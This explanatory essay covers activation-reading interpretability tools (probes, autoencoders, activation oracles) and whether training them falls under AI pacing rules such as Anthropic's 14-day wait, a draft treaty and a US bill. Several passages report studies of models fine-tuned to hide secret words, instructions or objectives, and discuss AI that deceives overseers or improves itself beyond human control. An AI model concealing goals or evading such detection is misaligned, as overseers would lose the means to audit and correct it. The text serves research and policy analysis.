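The formula scales v to the length of h without changing v's direction. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the code shrinks v to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). The researchers had first tried replacing h, as LatentQA does, but the vectors at the placeholders then grew by a factor of up to 100,000 by the time they reached the injection point.

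In the three open models, training changes only a small set of added weights. This technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. Karvonen and colleagues used a rank of 64, which means B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B and A together have 524,288 weights, about 3% as many as W.

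The main tests used target models with hidden information. In one, other researchers had fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, it recovered a hidden instruction from the Llama model 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so it had to generalise to them. Across four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat all earlier methods on three, including methods that only query the model. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrong and don't indicate when an answer is uncertain.

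### The decoders of 2026

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that decoders learn some of this guessing from the LatentQA data, because many of its questions concern details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, and the decoder has to answer anyway. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also supplied activations from five layers instead of one, trained on text that the target model had written, and doubled the injection strength. With 50 million tokens of training, the score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The new oracles still often state invented details as fact, and extra training on narrow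 tasks did not make them better than simple linear probes at those tasks.

Other decoders explain features rather than activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature into Gemma 3 and trains the model to write a short description of that feature. The target descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public collection. Language models wrote most of them by summarising the passages on which each feature was most active. The layers up to the insertion point stay fixed so that the directions keep their meaning, and training changes the layers above it.

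Their best decoder used the 27-billion-weight model and 48,000 training pairs. Its descriptions agreed with the existing ones for 52.3% of new features that met the same quality standard as the training pairs, and for 56.1% of a stricter selection. The same model without this training scored under 2% on both. Training on 1,500 pairs was enough for most of the gain, reaching 36.4% and 41.3%. Decoders built on the smallest model, which has a billion weights, never exceeded 20% on either set. Agreement is a limited measure, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, because a decoder that learned to repeat the mistakes in Neuronpedia would score well. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

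In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together without needing correct answers. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. As in a sparse autoencoder, the loss measures the reconstruction error. Both models start as copies of the target, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer being studied. Without preparation, these copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and training favours those that lead to the best reconstruction. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable. After fine-tuning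 on the summaries alone, the pair typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

### Reading the activation or guessing

An oracle's answer may be fluent but have little to do with the activation. Most of an oracle's training is predicting nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text around the activation and answer from that, as anyone with the transcript could. Researchers call this text inversion. To rule it out, they need to ask questions whose answers do not appear in the text.

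*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced such a test. The researchers fine-tune a target model on facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, then give it a prompt that contains only a person's name. In the original test, LatentQA decoders were not significantly better than chance. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated it, accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset, so the facts may be hard to read by any method.

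Jakkli and colleagues tested the original oracles more strictly. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. From the target's replies they picked 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that don't reveal whether the problem is complete. An oracle that reads the target's state should answer differently in the two cases. The oracle gave the same answer in both cases for 53 of the 54 fragments. It also did worse than the probe on the sycophancy task, with an AUC of 0.60. A language-model judge rated about half of its answers to questions about the target's reasoning as vague or generic.

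Bauer and colleagues, who include Karvonen and Nanda, reply that some of the poor results come from the scoring. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, which lowers accuracy to chance even if the probability of "Yes" rises when it should. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. This is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't obviously explain the 0.60, which was already an AUC, and it doesn't address the result on missing facts.

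There is also evidence that decoders extract some information from activations. When Jakkli and colleagues weakly steered a target model towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. A language model given the text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. The natural language autoencoder allows a more direct test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbits in the description to mice, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

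The same decoder makes false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training doesn't reduce. For example, its description of a passage about Korean history may name a Korean chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. For oracles, asking repeatedly helps. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only a fifth of the cases remained. A decoder's answer is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, but it is weak evidence until someone confirms it by another method.

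### A frozen original and a retrained copy

A decoder that starts as a copy of the target also inherits the information in the target's weights. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), a conference version of the Jakkli study, treats this as a separate reason for doubt, since an oracle is itself a capable language model. Qwen3 models have learned about events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre but tend to avoid discussing them. When the researchers asked the oracle whether the target was hiding something, it answered yes and gave details, but it sometimes gave more details with no activation inserted, so the answers came from its own weights. The fine-tuning had apparently also made the oracle less likely than the original model to avoid the subject, although nobody had trained it to do that.

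Sharing an origin with the model may also keep a decoder from revealing some of the model's traits. A LessWrong post, *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe …*, describes two oracles that were trained from models with an implanted quirk and rarely identified it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had better results with a decoder that started from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Auditing agents that used the decoder could identify the objective without access to the training data. The methods and models differ too much to say why the results did.

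The frozen target and the trained decoder can share one copy of the original weights in memory. Karvonen and colleagues' code for the open models does this by switching the added LoRA weights off to record an activation and on again to train the decoder. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they did not add weights and instead updated every weight in a copy of the model. In both cases, they fine-tuned a general-purpose language model without changing the model under study.

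Training does not necessarily make the copy a better language model, because the loss rewards answers about activations. Heavy training can also narrow what the copy can do. Some decoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on two or three million context-prediction examples ignored the question on one test and tried to reproduce the preceding text. The decoder is not always a copy of the target. Meng and colleagues froze their 27-billion-weight decoder and a 1-billion-weight model, and trained only a linear map from the small model's features to the decoder. The combination did slightly better than a decoder built from the small model.

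The auxiliary modules can be ranked by how general the trained object is, from a single vector to a full language model.

| Module | What training changes | What the module produces |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One vector and a constant | One number |
| Sparse autoencoder or transcoder | An encoder and a decoder matrix | Feature strengths and a vector |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Many such matrices | Feature strengths and a vector for each layer |
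| SAEVerbalizer | The upper layers of a language model | A short description of a feature |
| Activation Oracle, open models | Small matrices added to a language model | Answers to any question in words |
| Activation Oracle, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Every weight of a language model | Answers to any question in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | A language model and a truncated second one | Descriptions in words, and activations rebuilt from them |

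This order does not follow the number of weights trained. A cross-layer transcoder can be far larger than its target model but cannot generate text. Turning Gemma-2-9B-IT into an oracle adds fewer weights than a large sparse autoencoder for the same model contains, but the oracle is a language model that can hold a conversation.

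## The view that this is ordinary tool-building

Two arguments support the view that training a deception probe is ordinary tool-building. The first is that the work doesn't improve any general-purpose model, and that fitting a probe or a dictionary is statistics on measurements. The second is that a rule intended to slow AI capabilities shouldn't hold back work intended to make AI safer. The arguments are easy to confuse because both would exempt the deception probe, but the first depends on what is trained and the second on why, so they would exempt different kinds of work.

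### The object argument

Fitting a linear probe to detect lies is like calibrating a thermometer. A thermometer maker puts an unmarked thermometer in melting ice and then in boiling water, marks the level of the liquid each time, and divides the space between the marks into degrees. This calibrates the thermometer without improving the water. Similarly, fitting the probe uses measurements from the target model on labelled lies and honest statements, and leaves the model unchanged.

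On this view, fitting a probe by gradient descent is still tool-building. Balasubramanian and Feizi's averaging method needs no training, yet in the earlier four-prompt example it gave the same direction as logistic regression. A rule that counted logistic regression as AI training and averaging as arithmetic could treat two identical probes differently. It seems more sensible to judge the resulting probe, which is a list of weights that turns an activation into one number and can't write code, plan an experiment or train another model.

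The comparison with calibration is weaker for sparse autoencoders, because nobody has a list of the true features to calibrate them against. Korznikov and colleagues' tests showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the true features. A closer comparison is factor analysis, which psychologists use to look for a few underlying traits behind many test answers. Factor analysis is still statistics on recorded data, and a sparse autoencoder that works poorly as an instrument doesn't become a general-purpose model as a result.

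One version of the object argument also relies on the assistant model's weights staying fixed. They do, but they would also stay fixed if the assistant wrote all the code for training its own successor, so fixed weights can't show that a job is ordinary tool-building. The argument has to rest on what the job produces, which gives it little force against a rule that limits which AI systems may do research.

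### The purpose argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he named interpretability as one area that would benefit. He also wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions.

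On this reasoning, a rule that slowed interpretability as much as capabilities would defeat its own purpose. Suppose AI will reach a dangerous level of capability in two years, and reliable tools for detecting deception are three years away. If the rule halved the speed of both, the danger would come in four years and the tools in six, widening the gap from one year to two. If it halved only the speed of capabilities, the tools would still take three years and would be ready a year before the danger.

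A stronger form of the argument is that safety researchers should also have the newest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If so, making safety researchers wait for a better assistant would hinder that defense.

Some people do not expect the exempted work to succeed in time, which is a reason not to rely on it but not a reason to stop it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he says this holds even after allowing for AI companies' plans, which he calls nebulous, to speed up safety research with AI.

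### Anthropic's 14-day wait

The waiting period that Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026 is the clearest example of the purpose argument in practice. A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

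Under the commitment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step. According to The Straits Times, he has also said that Anthropic may lengthen it and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next one.

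Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the restriction does not apply to work on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports the same exemption and adds that the wait gives human researchers time to examine the new model.

Neither the quoted commitment nor these reports mention sparse autoencoders or probes, so applying the rule to them is an inference. The result depends on the new model's role:

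- If the new model is the target, the rule has little bearing on the job. Researchers who train a deception probe on its activations, by themselves or with an older model as their assistant, are doing what the wait is supposed to make time for.
- If the new model is the assistant, it needs the exemption or at least a safety purpose. It could train the deception probe once Anthropic had cleared it for internal use. It could not spend the same days training a probe to find out which data would make its successor better at coding.

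The need for clearance is separate from the work's purpose. Requiring clearance makes particular sense for interpretability, because a model that would hide something is a bad choice to build the tools for finding it.

### The 60 to 90 days proposed for law

Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait on all frontier companies. In the passage that Lifland quotes, he argues that recursive self-improvement is a spectrum rather than all-or-nothing. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write data-filtering code and make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a future model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor does the same. He proposes a waiting period to draw a line between the two. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

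During this period, a company could not use a markedly more capable new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Anthropic's own commitment is worded slightly differently and concerns what research is aimed at. An interpretability project aimed at safety that happened to reveal a better way to train models would comply with the commitment. It might still break a law against using the model to enhance its successors, unless the law made an explicit exception. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists "likely narrow exceptions" for alignment, security and safety work in its summary of the proposal. Hot Air is a partisan opinion site hostile to the plan, so this is weak evidence of what a law would contain. The proposal also comes from an essay rather than a draft statute, and legislators might not keep the difference in wording.

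Most of the criticism has been about the length of the wait. Olle Häggström said Anthropic's 14 days were so inadequate that they left him nearly speechless. He assumed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that no progress would happen during each wait. Even then, the policy would delay that loss by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He also criticised Amodei for not adopting a longer wait unless competitors do the same, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. His complaint is about the length of the wait rather than the exemption for safety work, so a longer wait with the same exemption would partly meet it, although he would prefer Anthropic to stop altogether.

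Lifland is more positive. He considers waiting periods promising but wants a longer one, and he prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. His group modelled the effects, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
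|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 for Lifland | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates agree reasonably well, but they are not independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress will accelerate. Lifland's estimates are also medians of wide distributions, and those for waits of 60 to 90 days generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are so short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

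This explanation also weakens the case for the exemption. If the previous model is nearly as good, safety researchers would lose little by using it for two weeks. If an agency extended the wait to many months, researchers would lose more, but a company would also gain more by describing capabilities work as safety work.

### Where the two arguments come apart

The difference between the arguments shows up in jobs other than the deception probe.

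| Job | Object argument | Purpose argument |
|---|---|---|
| Training a deception probe for a safety audit | Tool-building | Exempt |
| Training a probe that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription | Tool-building | Not exempt |
| Retraining the target model so that it lies less | Not tool-building | Exempt |
| Training a sparse autoencoder to choose data that will make the successor better at coding | Tool-building, until the successor trains on the data | Not exempt |

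Like the deception probe, the commercial probe is statistics on measurements, so the object argument covers it. The purpose argument does not cover it, because the probe has no safety purpose. However, Anthropic's commitment probably would not stop a new model from building it, because the aim is to keep customers, not to improve future models. A rule based on purpose can list forbidden purposes or permitted ones, and much ordinary commercial work is on neither list.

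Retraining is the more serious case. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) to make its models better aligned. Both are used directly to build general-purpose models. If a newly cleared model did some of this work during its first 14 days, the exemption would apparently allow it. The model would then be helping to train its own successor, which is the kind of activity the waiting period is meant to slow. There may be good reasons to permit this, but it can't be justified on the grounds that probes are harmless instruments.

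### Tools that serve both purposes

The first objection to the tool-building view is that the same tool can serve both safety and capabilities. A company could use the deception probe to audit a model before release, or to remove deceptive answers from its successor's training data. The second use might make the successor both safer and more useful to customers. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as calling current models a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

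A defender of the object argument can reply that this is true of most instruments. A microscope can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the usual response is to restrict the weapon. By the same reasoning, a rule would leave the probe's training alone and restrict how the company may use the results to change the successor. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes that calling the probe a tool does not settle how a rule should treat the whole project.

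This objection is more of a problem for the purpose argument, because the results of a project started for one purpose can later be used for another. If a new model trains an autoencoder for a safety audit on the third day, the reported commitment doesn't stop another team from using it for capabilities research on the fifteenth. That team would then start with a tool built during the two-week delay. How much this matters depends on whether such tools make models more capable in practice.

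The exemption matters mainly for projects that aim to improve both safety and capabilities, or whose aim is unclear. Anthropic's restriction applies to research aimed at improving capabilities, so even without the exemption it would not cover research aimed only at safety.

### Who applies the label

The second objection is that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer who is sceptical of Anthropic's motives, raises this objection about the 14 days. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could distinguish capabilities work from safety work. But the developer objects that Amodei does not say who, if anyone, will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model, or publish the record. The post also cites Amodei's own statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a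 complete solution" against him.

Anthropic's best reply is that it has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee, and that Amodei wants a law requiring them at every frontier company. These evaluators could look for evidence of a project's purpose in records such as project proposals, requests for computing time, and messages about who will receive the results. METR's staff had already been inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29.

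In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment to evaluators but thinks companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Hot Air argues that the available evaluators are too closely tied to Anthropic to be independent. Even if that were right, it would be a reason to have government staff do the job, which Amodei's proposal allows.

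This objection is weaker against the object argument, because that argument doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. An inspector would still need to see the training code and the target's weight file, but wouldn't have to judge whether a researcher was sincere.

### When the instrument is a language model

Activation decoders are the hardest case for the object argument. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 is a fully retrained copy of a general-purpose language model, with an ability the original lacks, so it is no longer obvious that no general-purpose model gains anything. The oracle can also hold a conversation, which makes a thermometer a poor comparison.

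One reply is that the copy gains only the ability to describe activations and may lose other abilities, as some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' decoders did. But fine-tuning can also cause unintended changes in a copy's general behaviour. For example, the oracle for Qwen3 became more willing to discuss subjects that the original model avoided.

The object argument holds for probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders because modules of these forms cannot do general-purpose work on their own. This is true even of the cross-layer transcoder with more than ten times as many weights as its target, although anyone who measures training by its size may see that differently. For a decoder, which is a retrained copy of a model, the argument also requires that the copy be no better than the original at anything except reading activations. A developer could check this by giving both models the same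 tests of coding, mathematics and research. If the decoder did better, it would be hard to call it only an instrument, whatever its developer had trained it for.

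## The view that this is AI training and falls under limits on training

Rules based only on the act of training make an activation decoder easier to classify, because nobody has to decide whether it is an instrument. Under these rules, all that matters is that its weights changed during a training run and how many operations the run took, so a deception probe gets no special treatment for its purpose. The practical argument for such rules is that they keep companies from deciding for themselves what counts as safety work. The number of operations in a run is the same whatever the staff intended, and an inspector with access to the chips can at least try to count them.

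The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), has drafted an international treaty along these lines. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead the agreement without trusting each other, so neither could rely on the other's word about what a training run was for. But governments can locate and monitor the thousands of expensive, specialised chips needed to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues also want limits low enough to leave a margin for error, because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model.

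They have little sympathy for the strongest version of the purpose argument, which says AI systems should be free to speed up safety research. Relying on AI systems to do this during a short pause would be "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Early systems might not be able to solve the problem, more capable ones would be more dangerous to create, and researchers might not be able to trust or control either. This is a good reason not to count on automated safety research arriving in time, but it isn't evidence that training a probe is dangerous, and the treaty's wording doesn't imply that it is.

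### Whether a dictionary is an AI

The treaty's definitions are in *Article II*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Probes, autoencoders and decoders don't appear in those definitions or in the two articles that limit training and research, so applying the treaty to these modules is an inference.

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Most of this definition fits the training of a sparse autoencoder, and the treaty lists the weights and biases of a neural network as examples of parameters. But a sparse autoencoder may not count as an "AI", which the treaty defines as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that acts in the physical, social or digital world. This includes systems that cope with unpredictable conditions or improve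 with experience.

On a narrow reading, neither a dictionary nor a probe counts as an AI, because rebuilding a list of numbers takes no cognition and a probe only multiplies and adds. On a broad reading, a probe that recognises lies in unfamiliar conversations is a very limited AI, because a person needs cognition to do the same. The narrow reading seems more natural, since the broad one would also cover spam filters. But the drafters may not mind that, because the treaty doesn't restrict small training runs.

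There is no such doubt about an activation decoder, because it is a fine-tuned language model and the definition of a training run explicitly includes fine-tuning.

Whether fitting a module counts as training an AI could also depend on how a company uses the module. If it ships the target model with the deception probe built in as a monitor, an inspector could reasonably regard the two as one AI. The probe's few thousand weights would then be among that AI's parameters, and fitting them would be part of its training. The same applies to a transcoder that permanently replaces one of the target's MLPs. But when researchers compute an autoencoder's loss at the target's output, they optimise only the autoencoder, even though the gradients pass through the target, so under Article II they are not training the target.

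### Three thresholds

*Article IV* limits the size of training runs, with a lower limit for post-training, which is any training of a model after its first, general round. The treaty would create an agency, the ISIA, to apply the limits.

| Size of the run | First training of a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report first, then wait for approval | Report first, then wait for approval |
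| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report first, then wait for approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

At the speed Article II gives for the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, 16 of them would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would ban new runs of either size.

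A sparse autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, so if it counts as an AI, it is a new one, and its training is limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a decoder that starts as a copy of a language model counts as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP. Article II also counts any training of an AI created before the treaty takes effect as post-training, and this includes any decoder built from one of today's models. The module that most resembles a general-purpose model therefore gets the strictest limit, and no one has to judge its purpose.

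Training a single probe or an ordinary one-layer autoencoder takes far less than 10²² FLOP. Large suites are harder to classify. McDougall and colleagues trained hundreds of autoencoders for one target model, and the treaty doesn't specify whether that is hundreds of training runs or one. Article II counts a large hyperparameter search as a training run if it updates parameters, and training a suite with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels looks like such a search. It is also unclear whether the compute used to run the target model counts. If a researcher streams activations, running the target and training the module could be parts of the same "computational process".

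A run above 10²² FLOP would face real delays. The government concerned would have to send the agency all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give its staff supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't reply within thirty days, the run is approved, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. Scher and colleagues add that runs of this size could use only approved methods, because a novel one would suggest somebody had done forbidden research. This restriction suits interpretability badly. TopK, JumpReLU and cross-layer transcoders were all new training methods within the past few years, and a large run using the next such design would look suspicious whether or not it was dangerous.

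The treaty does consider purpose when granting exemptions. Its Executive Council can exempt specific activities by a two-thirds vote, and safety evaluations are the first example listed. An exemption can allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision or create a presumption of approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A deception probe trained for an audit would plausibly count as part of a safety evaluation, but it would be too small to need an exemption. A huge exploratory dictionary might need one, but it is less clearly part of an evaluation. The main difference from Anthropic's exemption for safety work is that an outside body would decide, and in advance. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so a two-thirds vote would require both.

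Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, whatever their actual purpose. A laboratory that trained an oversized decoder without authorisation therefore could not defend itself by proving that it only wanted to read activations.

### Research on training methods

A cap on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would match a run 81 times as large today. The treaty therefore also restricts research, in Article VIII.

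The restricted category most relevant to interpretability covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if the improvements would make models more capable or make AI development or use more efficient. A division of the agency would sort restricted research into Controlled, which could continue under monitoring, and Banned, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

Article II excludes from this category any method that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. This seems to put most interpretability work outside Article VIII, including recording activations, fitting probes to them and steering. Training an autoencoder does change the autoencoder's own parameters, but nobody creates frontier models that way, so a better way to train autoencoders is also outside the category.

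The exclusion stops applying once the results are used to shape training. The treaty's list of methods includes data curation, so a project that used probes to identify which data would make a successor better at coding would be restricted research. The list also includes ways of dividing training among many chips. A team training a 94-billion-weight cross-layer transcoder might well invent a new way to do this, and it would probably work for language models too.

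The exclusion doesn't cover decoders, because building one changes the parameters of a trained model, even if that model is a copy. Even so, a new method for building decoders would be restricted only if it improved the methods used for frontier models and made models more capable or AI work more efficient. It is unclear whether the ability to describe activations is a capability in this sense.

A less prominent clause might cover more interpretability work than the main one. Article VIII also restricts "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware", with no condition about frontier models. Academic researchers often have little computing power, and a student who found a way to train autoencoders on a gaming computer would fall under the literal wording. The drafters have a serious reason to worry about such methods, since the treaty depends on monitoring data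 centres and governments could hardly monitor every home computer. But that worry is about general-purpose models and applies little to autoencoders.

Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions can have negligible side effects outside AI, even if they must be "somewhat broad within AI", which includes interpretability. They have also acknowledged that they don't yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. The draft leaves much of this to the agency's research division, which could interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and change the definitions. Hard cases would go to a committee, and the draft gives little indication of how the committee would rule.

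The three articles treat a training run the same whether a human or an AI started it. They apply the same rules to an agent that trains a thousand small probes overnight as to a student who trains one by hand. The authors did consider automation. They fear that AI systems able to do AI research could set off a rapid feedback loop, and they want the halt to come before such systems exist. If it came later, they write, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. The three articles don't restrict the running of an assistant model in this way. Article VIII would still apply to an agent that searched for better ways to train frontier models, because it restricts the research whoever does it.

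### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Developers would then need a federal charter, as Scripps News reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders announced the bill with Representative Greg Casar at the start of September 2026. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that they formally introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23 and H.R. 10538 on September 24.

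The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, a threshold the head of the department would adjust every year. An earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no number. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one.

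The treaty's thresholds apply to the size of the training run, while the bill's threshold, as reported, applies to the size of the model to be changed. This difference doesn't matter for a probe. A researcher who fits a deception probe to the activations of a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train has not trained, modified or fine-tuned that model, and the probe itself is far below the thresholds.

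Now suppose the researcher wants to ask questions in words and turns a copy of the same model into an activation decoder. The original stays frozen, but the copy is also a system that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the pause apparently forbids fine-tuning it. This would be true even if the fine-tuning took a tiny fraction of that computation and was meant to detect deception. Training only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, would probably also be forbidden, since LoRA is a way of fine-tuning a model. The researcher might argue that the copy's original weight matrices are intact and that the added weights are a separate module, and the bill's final wording would have to settle whether that is enough to make the training legal.

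The table applies both sets of rules to jobs on a covered model, assuming that each training run is below 10²² FLOP and uses no new training method. Neither set of rules mentions these jobs, so the answers are inferences.

| Job | Treaty | Bill, during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a probe or autoencoder to the model's recorded activations | No oversight | Allowed |
| Steering the model with a feature | Not a training run | Unclear, depending on whether "modify" refers only to weights |
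| Fine-tuning a copy of the model into a decoder | No oversight | Apparently barred |
| Fine-tuning a smaller, uncovered model to read the covered model's activations | No oversight | Allowed |
| Retraining the model so that it lies less | No oversight | Barred |

The last row shows that the purpose of a training run matters little under either rule. The bill would stop a small retraining run that almost everyone would welcome, and the treaty would not restrict a run of the same size that made the model lie more.

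Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took at most about half the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Researchers could therefore keep turning open models of that size into decoders during the pause. The restriction would mainly affect companies studying their own largest models, which are the models that most need study.

### What "AI building AI" would cover

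Another part of the bill, which has no close counterpart in the treaty's three articles, concerns the assistant model. Public descriptions of its scope vary. The Standard reports a restriction on systems that could help create superintelligence. Scripps News quotes Casar saying that the bill bans "AI building AI". In the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he speaks of the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes the target as models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

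These descriptions have very different consequences for the deception-probe job. Almost any good coding model could help create superintelligence in some small way, so the broadest description might cover the assistant whatever it was working on. Taken literally, "AI building AI" covers an agent that trains a sparse autoencoder if the autoencoder is an AI, which raises the Article II difficulty again. The two narrower descriptions would leave out an agent that trains probes for a human researcher, because a probe is not a more advanced version of the agent and the human is still involved. Casar's emphasis on replacing humans suggests he has the narrower idea in mind, but a court would go by the statute rather than his remarks.

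Most of these descriptions concern what a system can do rather than what it is used for. The restriction therefore applies to an assistant with the forbidden capacity even when it only labels features, but not to an assistant without that capacity, even when it helps with a successor's training code.

Roll Call reports a related ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. An agent that fits a probe to a copy of itself modifies nothing, but one that finds a feature in its own activations and uses it to steer itself comes closer to modifying its own functions. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025), is narrower on this point. It refers to a capacity to modify or enhance functions "independently" and in ways that could plausibly circumvent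 human control, so an experiment set up and supervised by researchers would probably fall outside it.

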